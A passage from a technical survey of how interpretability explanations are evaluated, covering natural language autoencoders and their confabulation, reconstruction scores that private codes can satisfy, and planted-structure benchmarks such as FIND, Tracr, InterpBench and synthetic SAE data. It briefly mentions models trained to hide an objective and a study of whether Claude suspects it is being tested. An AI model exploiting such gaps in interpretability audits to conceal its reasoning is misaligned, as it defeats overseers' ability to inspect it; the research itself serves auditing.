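Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out the problem. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any reversible rewriting, such as exchanging "red" and "blue" everywhere. Build a new pair that applies $\sigma$ after the verbalizer and undoes it before the reconstructor. The new pair's reconstruction of $h$ is

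$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, so every score is too, but a person who reads the new explanations will get the color of every red or blue object wrong. The proof shows that such pairs are possible but doesn't show how often training produces them, so the score could still be correlated with accuracy among the NLAs that people actually train.

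Denamganaï tested two released NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, by giving each one's explanations to the other's reconstructor, which then ranked candidate descriptions of the conversation. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own on Qwen's explanations. But Qwen's reconstructor did worse than Gemma's own on some of the tests with Gemma's explanations, which suggests that Gemma's explanation writer and reconstructor had developed conventions of their own.

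### Starting from false summaries

The score cannot distinguish between such pairs, so the warm start may largely determine whether the explanation is true. One team tested this by repeating the training for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the warm start, for which it asked Claude to write false summaries instead of its best guesses. Denamganaï recounts that the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, but a model that checked its claims against the text judged only 0.7% of them plausible.

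Starting from false summaries hurt reconstruction at first. After the warm start, the FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary NLA, but joint training then closed nearly all of the gap. Claude usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries. The part of an explanation that describes the final token contributes most to reconstruction, so this small amount of true text may have been enough. The false claims may also have varied with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

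The ordinary NLA was not much better: only 7.6% of its claims were judged plausible, down from 21% after the warm start. These figures come from a small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's standard setup. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made claims that were far more accurate, despite a lower FVE of about 0.61. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often NLAs for larger models are wrong, but much better evidence that nearly all of an NLA's claims can be wrong even when its FVE is good.

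### Confabulation during training

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports high rates of confabulation in all four released NLAs tested. A judge model marked between 76% and 93% of claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a passage about a singer named Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The judge checked claims against the text, so it could mark a claim as unsupported even if it was true of the model, for example if it described an association that the text brought up.

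The researchers also retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked them during training. They combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. The index rose with the FVE in all three models, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But they are evidence against treating a rising FVE as a sign that the claims are becoming more reliable. They also contrast with the flat rate that Anthropic reported for Claude.

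The explanations also became more informative, as measured by how well a reader model answered questions that distinguished a text from a closely related one. In Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but those for identifying a book's historical period and for describing how the model solved mathematics problems later declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and gradually replaces useful information with whatever helps the reconstructor most.

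### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor having to commit to one answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be one of four vectors of length 1, pointing right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But right and left average to zero, and with activations and predictions of length 1, the lowest possible expected loss is

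$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the remaining candidates. This equals 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Suppose the true vector $h$ is $(1, 0)$ and the noisy copy is $0.8h + 0.6\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. If the copy is $(0.5, 0.36)$, "right" and "up" are both likely, and the best estimate of the original without an explanation is about $(0.45, 0.29)$, with a squared error of 0.39. Once "horizontal" rules out "up", the best estimate is about $(0.80, 0)$ and the error falls to 0.04. The verbalizer's reward adds up these errors over many levels of noise, so the same statement is now rewarded.

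The table gives the share of claims that the judge marked as unsupported or contradicted.

| Subject model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations stayed about as informative, since a reader could use them to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options about 96% of the time, nearly the same as with the original method. The drop in confabulation is real, but most claims still lack support. The example with four directions also doesn't explain why confabulation should fall, because the new reward, like the old one, never compares a claim with the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the text supports the claims or that the claims accurately describe the model's workings.

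### Rewarding accurate claims

A more direct repair is to reward the claims themselves. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The judge checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would come next against continuations that the subject model had written. If $s$ is the judge's score, the verbalizer received an extra reward of

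$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

with $\beta$ set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

The explanations became vaguer when the researchers penalized false claims throughout training. For a notice about Korean classes that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA invented a language club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty avoided this mistake by describing an academic event in a "likely university setting". The researchers therefore used the judge that penalized false claims only for a final 50 steps after the usual 500. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate and hardly affected vagueness. The NLA became somewhat worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations, but its other scores did not change meaningfully.

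This repair is limited because the judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state. Auditors most want to rely on these claims. If claims about the text become more accurate, the uncheckable ones may have improved too, but the training doesn't directly reward that.

### Training the subject model

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, and this failed in another way. The reward went up because the verbalizer had learned to package its sentences differently, while a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. Dingeto then left the verbalizer alone and changed the subject model. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the model's activations during training. The total loss is

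$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

where $w$ sets how much the predictors matter. The model learns to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read. New probes, which took no part in the training, then check whether the facts are really there.

On the template texts, NLAs trained on the new activations got the chosen facts right nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's language loss rose by only 0.001. The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. The verbalizer's claims that a word appeared in the recent text were right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe did better than the verbalizer, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

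These results suggest using the NLA to propose claims and a probe to verify them. Dingeto also found that an explainer rewarded by the reconstruction score can maintain its score while producing false explanations, so the score is a poor check of whether an explanation is true.

RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance and could label, so an auditor can't use it to look for a motive that nobody has thought of. Developers would have to build it into training, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. Keeping 64 chosen words readable did no clear harm, but keeping 512 readable noticeably worsened the model's predictions. The method also shows what an activation stores but not whether the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, changing the stored content barely affected behaviour.

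### Identifying a state without explaining it

More accurate details would still not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterizes what it does. Their example explanation is that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. A false clause about the model estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only to the extent that its wording changed the reconstruction.

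A true description may not show how the model reached its answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that used only the fact that they refer to Texas would give them the same score.

Anthropic's deletion test does not answer this objection, because all the deleted claims were about the input text. Šekrst and Geld also point out that false claims close to the text's subject mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness in meaning. The steering experiments are a better reply, since replacing "reward" with "penalty" changed both the reconstruction and the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the model's choice, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards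 certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards. They make a similar point about Anthropic's study of whether Claude suspects it is being tested.

Denamganaï measured something close to this difference. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote a short true description and up to eight rivals that changed one or two of its claims. Another model read the NLA's explanation and tried to pick out the true one. If $A$ is the average share of rivals that rank below the true description, and $F$ is the same share when the explanation comes from a different conversation, the gain is

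$$\frac{A-F}{1-F}$$

A reader with $F$ = 0.60 and $A$ = 0.65 has a gain of 12.5%. The actual gains were 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when the model read the conversation itself. When the alternatives were true descriptions of other conversations, Qwen's gains were 58% to 74%. The explanations were good enough to identify the conversation but helped little in spotting a false detail.

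Those descriptions were all about the text. In another test, Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could tell from the activation, so the activation contained the information, but the verbalizer's explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little about its role.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using such explanations as evidence. An independent test must be able to refute the explanation, claims that identify a state must be separate from claims about what it does, and the standard of proof must be higher when being wrong would have worse consequences. They suggest applying the first condition with a test based on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits the clause about what the state does, then runs the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction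 doesn't change, the score is not evidence for the clause. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

This would take much less work than analysing a whole circuit, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Steering worked only about half the time even for the rabbit rhyme, where there was already other evidence of a plan. A failure could therefore mean either that the clause is false or that the reconstructor turned the edit into the wrong direction.

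## Models with a planted structure

When an explanation fails a test on a language model, either the explanation or the test may be at fault, and there is no known correct explanation to check against. Researchers can avoid this problem by building something with a known explanation and running the explainer or the scoring method on it. Dingeto used template texts in this way to find private codes. Other researchers have trained whole language models to hide an objective. Most planted structures are simpler. They include functions with no inner parts, small networks that run a known program, and activations mixed from known features.

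### Functions with known descriptions

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote over 2,000 small functions and asked language models to work out what each one does. The models could choose inputs and read the outputs, but couldn't see the code.

A thousand of the functions take numbers, and most are standard formulas such as a straight line or a sine wave. Some have random noise added to the output, and some return unrelated values for some range of inputs. Another thousand edit strings, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to one concept, such as "plants and botany", and 60 respond to either of two, like a polysemantic neuron. Others return a fact, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

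To make the concept functions, the researchers prompted Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to answer 1 if a word fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The function's value is the probability of a 1. Words that people had linked to a concept averaged 0.85, and words linked to other concepts averaged 0.08. The planted answer is only approximately right because the function depends on how Vicuna classifies words. For "road transport", a bus scores 0.98 and a bicycle 0.41.

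For a numeric function $f$, the explainer writes its own code $g$, which passes if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]} < 0.1$$

for inputs between −128 and 128. For string functions, the researchers compare the outputs of the two programs on ten test inputs. To score a description in words, a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna reads it along with three examples, one from the function and two from other functions, and picks the one that fits. It does this ten times per function, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

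The table gives the success rates of GPT-4, the best explainer in the study.

| Functions | What GPT-4 wrote | Chose its own inputs | Saw fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings | Description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts | Description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | Description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, by the researchers' count. These results are for 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how well current explainers would do. Agents tended to start by testing common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Giving them ten examples, two of them related to the concept, mostly solved this problem. The agents also overlooked small exceptions.

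A description can score well despite such mistakes. If a function returns capitals except for countries in South America, only two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so a description that leaves it out can still get eight right. GPT-4 described the "road transport" function as responding to ground transportation vehicles, although it had tried "train" and the function had returned only 0.13. That description is too broad, but the test would only expose the error if one of the wrong options were something like a train.

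One numeric function stays at 9.7 and then drops to 0.7 at around $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50, but its code put the drop between −6 and 0. The error is about 0.04, so the code would pass. A mistake over a narrow interval has little effect on a score averaged over a wide range, much as a single "bus stop" hardly lowers a simulation score.

### A program compiled into a transformer

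FIND tests descriptions of behaviour, but not of mechanisms. To test descriptions of mechanisms, researchers need a network whose inner workings they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on each token separately into MLPs, and operations that gather information from other tokens into attention heads.

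One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It first sets $s_i$ to 1 if token $i$ is "x" and to 0 otherwise, and then averages:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} s_j$$

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph, in which the tokens determine $s$ and $s$ determines $f$.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
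3. It builds a block for each variable. An MLP computes $s$, and an attention head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones computes $f$.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention, so $s$ goes in the first MLP and $f$ in the second attention layer. The other two layers do nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, and $s$ and $f$ take one each.
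6. It writes out the weight matrices.

On the input "xacx", the finished network produces these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f$, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the third token, for example, the head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the values 1, 0 and 0, so its output is 1/3.

The correct circuit is one MLP, one attention head and the connections between them and the input and output. Researchers can therefore check exactly which connections a circuit-finding method gets right. An early comparison on a few tasks, some compiled with Tracr, found no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, a method that learns by gradient descent which components to keep. Miller and colleagues found that even here the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation.

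Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, they have no superposition, and each variable has its own labelled dimensions, so a person can often read the answer directly from the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and much larger embeddings than ordinary transformers.

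Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program that counts "x" shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A program that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled version. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible position of a number in the sorted list, while the compressed one seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. Training had replaced part of the planted mechanism with another that gave the same answers, so the original program was no longer an exact ground truth.

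### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, address this by checking the mechanism during training. Their collection has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program, and the last contains a simplified version of the "Mary and John" circuit. The researchers assign each part of the circuit to a component of a new network, then train the network on three goals:

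- It should give the right answers.
- Swapping in a component's activation from another input should change the network's answer in the same way as the matching swap changes the circuit's answer.
- Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit should not change the answer.

The third goal is new, and a small network shows why it matters. Suppose that the circuit computes $3x+2$ in one step, and that the network computes

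$$y = a + b - c, \qquad a = 3x+2,\quad b = x,\quad c = x$$

Only $a$ belongs to the circuit. When $x = 1$, the output is 5. Replacing $a$ with its value at $x = 4$ changes the output to 14, as the circuit predicts, so the network meets the first two goals. But replacing $b$ with its value at $x = 4$ changes the output to 8, although $b$ should have no effect. Networks trained without the third goal contained components like $b$. In the 16 main models, which were trained with it, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer, and at worst did so 9% of the time.

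Even with the third goal, components outside the circuit can still affect the output. Suppose instead that $a = 3x$, $b = 2$ and $y = a + b$. Swapping $b$ never changes $y$, because $b$ is the same on every input, but setting $b$ to zero always lowers $y$ by 2. Gupta and colleagues found many such effects when they replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation). In the worst model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. They admit this may mean the planted circuits are "not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

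The planted circuits can also fail the usual faithfulness test. In the network for counting "x", ablating everything outside the circuit left only 28.9% of the answers within 0.1 of the original, and 84.1% within 0.25. These errors are large because the answers lie between 0 and 1. If an algorithm had proposed this circuit, the low score would have seemed like evidence against it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once produces unnatural activations, as it does in ordinary models.

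They then compared five ways of finding circuits. Each method ranks the network's connections, and its score is the AUROC, the chance that a connection in the planted circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing on the 16 models. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of connections instead of testing each one, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

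This ranking is clearer than earlier ones, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. But the ranking may partly reflect how the researchers planted the circuits. They trained each network until it met all three goals perfectly on held-out data, by which point its gradients were very small. They suggest the small gradients as one reason Subnetwork Probing and plain attribution patching did badly. If they are right, these methods might do better on networks with ordinary gradients.

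### Known features in synthetic activations

An SAE is used to find directions rather than circuits, so testing one requires activations made from known directions. Researchers can generate these without a language model. They choose a list of random directions, add a few together to make each activation, and give the SAE only the sums.

A case with three features in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let the directions be 120 degrees apart:

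$$f_1 = (1, 0),\quad f_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad f_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

They add up to zero. If only the first feature is active, the activation is $(1, 0)$, but for any positive $t$ it is also true that

$$(1,0) = (1+t)\,f_1 + t\,f_2 + t\,f_3$$

so infinitely many combinations reconstruct it exactly. As *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains, researchers usually get a unique answer by requiring that few features be active. Here, that correctly picks $t = 0$.

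Now suppose that exactly two of the features are active at a time. The first two add up to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which is $-f_3$, and the other pairs add up to $-f_1$ and $-f_2$. An SAE that learns these three sums as its directions can reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active direction, which is sparser than the two that the true features need. But no learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any planted one. An explainer could still describe each learned direction accurately, for example as "features 1 and 2 together", and the description would pass a detection test.

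Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs served as baselines earlier, ran a larger test of this kind. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, although it differs only slightly from BatchTopK. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

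In real models, some features are far more common than others. When the researchers reproduced this imbalance, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Reconstruction can look good in this setting because a feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$. The most common 9% of features, with frequencies between about 0.026 and 0.063, account for nearly 60% of the variance, so an SAE that finds only these can reconstruct most of it. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 activations, so missing them barely affects reconstruction, even though an auditor may be looking for a rare feature.

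How many features an SAE finds also depends on how many are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that SAEs generally can't recover all the planted features unless these are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a training algorithm that recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but each activation combined only three of them. The two results are compatible because three active features out of 4,096 is extremely sparse. The number of features in a typical language model activation is unknown.

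*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants features more like those researchers expect in language models. The standard set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can only be active when "dog" is. The SAEs have 4,096 features, because real SAEs are presumably also too small to hold everything a model represents.

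Again, the SAEs with the best reconstruction didn't find the best features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but matched the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the activation from only their first few features, had relatively poor reconstruction but found the best features.

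Even the best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88 at predicting when the planted features were active. Linear probes reached 0.974. The probes had the advantage of being trained on the correct labels, but their score shows that most of the information the SAEs missed was available in the activations.

One of the benchmark's scores pairs each SAE direction with a planted one and averages the cosine similarities, ignoring their sign. In the example with three features, $-f_1$ would count as a perfect match for $f_1$, although it is active only when the first feature isn't. Comparing when the features are active reveals the mistake, so it is worth reporting both scores.

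### Testing the scores on known features

Researchers can also use planted features to test whether a score is reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic activations and compared their ranking on three SAEBench scores with their true quality.

Sparse probing measures how well a few SAE features can identify a concept. Its scores tracked the match between learned and planted directions fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that involved at least one feature the SAEs were large enough to learn. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. On the easiest concepts, nearly all of them scored above 0.99 at the standard setting, although their directions matched the planted ones to very different degrees.

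The other two scores depend on removing features. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data with only male doctors, then measures how much of the bias disappears when the SAE features for gender are removed. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features for one profession damages only the classifier for that profession. At its standard setting, the perturbation score had a correlation of −0.03 with the match to the planted directions. The bias score had a correlation of 0.65 when 10 features were removed, but −0.64 when 500 were removed.

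Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the planted features. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the bias score, even at the standard setting. A researcher who saw such scores for a language model would have had no reason to suspect that the best SAE ranked twelfth.

Chanin couldn't test SAEBench's interpretability score this way because synthetic features have no texts for an explainer to read. So planted features can show whether an SAE found the right directions, and FIND can show whether an explainer describes a function correctly, but neither tests the whole process from a language model's activations to a written explanation.

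### How a pass can mislead

An explainer or a circuit-finding method that succeeds on a planted structure may rely on something that ordinary models lack, such as Tracr's labelled dimensions. Mueller and colleagues note that the tasks in InterpBench are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, while a language model's components take part in many.

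Researchers also tend to plant the kinds of structure their tools are meant to find. Every function in FIND has a short English description, though some neurons may not have one. Synthetic features are directions that add up, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real concepts may not be single directions, that nobody knows how many features or how much hierarchy to plant, and that real networks may contain things nobody has thought to include.

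Training can also produce a different mechanism from the one a programmer would write. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the inventors of RASP trained ordinary transformers on several tasks and compared their attention patterns with those of the matching programs. The similarity varied, and the pattern matched only partly for reversing a string. A method that finds the programmed solution every time might still miss the one a trained network uses.

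When the explainer is a language model, it could recall an answer instead of working it out. The FIND functions and the InterpBench circuits are public, along with their answers, so a newer model may have seen them in training. ACDC and SAEs don't have this problem. FIND's software can generate new functions, which prevents an explainer from recalling the exact answer. But a model that has read about the benchmark may still know to look for an interval where the function misbehaves, a hint it wouldn't have when explaining a real neuron.

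Researchers usually defend these tests by arguing that a failure is still informative. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about SAEs that fail on synthetic data. The argument is strong for SAEs because this data satisfies the method's assumption that features are directions.

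The argument is weaker when planting the structure may itself have caused the failure, as with the tiny gradients in InterpBench. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. It is therefore worth finding out why a method failed before giving up on it.

### Whether results carry over to ordinary models

It is hard to test whether rankings of methods carry over to ordinary models, because those models have no ground truth to rank against. Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, ran ACDC on them and on the planted networks at many settings, and measured accuracy after ablating the components ACDC rejected. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results for ordinary networks correlated more strongly with those for InterpBench's networks than with those for compiled ones. This is evidence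 that InterpBench's networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but the test used one method on very small networks, and doesn't show that ACDC would also beat Subnetwork Probing on a language model.

More evidence is available on SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several patterns from earlier work on language models that reappear in their synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly, two popular designs perform about equally, and supervised probes beat SAEs. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers knew these patterns before they built the benchmark. A stronger test would be to predict a new ranking from synthetic data and then check it on a language model.

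Matryoshka SAEs put general concepts first, which suits the hierarchies in this benchmark, but they still led when the researchers varied the depth of those hierarchies. However, when the strength of each feature varied more, the oldest SAE design matched the planted directions best. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had no hierarchies or correlated features, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that found fewer than 10% of the features when frequencies varied. Chanin found that the bias score was also sensitive to the data, with its correlation with true quality ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the synthetic data. A ranking from one planted dataset is therefore weak evidence unless it holds when the dataset changes.

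The best evidence that such results carry over to real models comes from a check that needs no ground truth. Chanin trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training, on the assumption that a good score should rise as an SAE improves. The perturbation score fell during training for every SAE when 50 or more features were removed. The bias score fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison, even at its standard setting. Both scores had also done badly on planted features. A version of sparse probing with many more datasets was the most reliable of the scores tested. This agreement between planted and real models covers only a few scores and one language model. It also concerns the quality of SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an explainer that does well on planted functions also describes real neurons well.

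## Human experts as the standard

Planted structures give researchers known answers, but only for models built to contain those structures. For ordinary models, researchers often rely on human judgement instead, either by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with one that experts have published.

### What the raters see

For *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that describes neurons in vision models, crowd workers judged how well each description matched the ten images that activated the neuron most. If a neuron fires only on dogs, "animal" fits all ten images as well as "dog" does, and the raters never see an image of a horse, which would not activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that this kind of rating measures only recall.

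In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead asked raters about images from the neuron's whole activation range. Each rater saw a description and 15 images and selected the images that matched the description. The score is the correlation between the raters' answers and the neuron's activations.

Human error is a serious problem for this method. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 images out of 50,000 show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. A second opinion helps less than one might expect. If 1% of images show the concept and two raters independently say yes, the probability that they are right is

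$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

The researchers used this calculation to combine ratings, usually with SigLIP's estimate for each image in place of the 1%. They also used SigLIP to choose the images that would affect the correlation most. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of testing 1,000 explanations from $108,000 to $720.

The best of five explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use language models to write descriptions scored only 0.12, and the researchers suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific. Raters who saw only the top images would also have missed this problem.

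Oikarinen and colleagues report that the human study ranked the methods in the same order as an automated score based on SigLIP. Some of that agreement arises because they also used SigLIP to help interpret the ratings. When they interpreted the ratings using the flat 1% instead of SigLIP, one method moved from fourth place to second on one of the two models, although its lead over third place was within the margin of error. They also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

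### Agreement between people and automated scores

People and models often agree when they do the same task. In the intruder test described earlier, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.87 between two people's scores on 40 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person saw only three to five sets of texts per feature, so these figures are rough.

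Measured agreement between human annotators and a model depends on the statistic used. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's work on 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. If most test texts clearly don't activate the feature, two readers will agree on nearly all of them, and the scores will depend on the few that remain.

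A judge model and human experts can also agree because an explanation is plausible, even if it is wrong. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain how the inputs that activate a feature relate to its effect on the output. For example, a feature might fire on "kitten" and promote words like "cute". A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported each connection. Two interpretability researchers rated 40 features without seeing the judge's ratings, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.81 and 0.78. This is good evidence that the judge rates explanations much as an expert would, but weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, since a link between kittens and cuteness sounds right whether or not the model uses it.

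People may also be unable to tell which texts activate a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, annotators compared generated texts with examples that had activated a feature. They rated 79% of the texts that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did. The study used this result for a different purpose, to show that its generated texts were fair tests.

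### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether experts with better tools could write better explanations of Gemma-2-2B's features than Delphi, EleutherAI's automated pipeline for explaining and scoring features. The researchers first reviewed Delphi's explanations of 50 features and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

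They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write test sentences, look at weaker activations, steer the model, and score and revise its explanations. Human interpretability researchers explained the same features using Neuronpedia, where they could also test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored all the explanations, including the researchers'. The table gives the average scores on 27 features.

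| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent roughly matched Delphi, and the experts had the best score on only one feature. The experts may have written worse explanations, or the scores may not have captured what the experts saw.

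Some individual features support the second reading. Delphi explained one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A text containing "so far" fits both explanations, so the extra cases shouldn't have lowered the score by nearly 40 points unless the scorer had trouble applying the longer description. Another expert explanation scored 30.5%. An uninformative explanation would usually score near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the scorer was probably drawing the wrong conclusions from this one.

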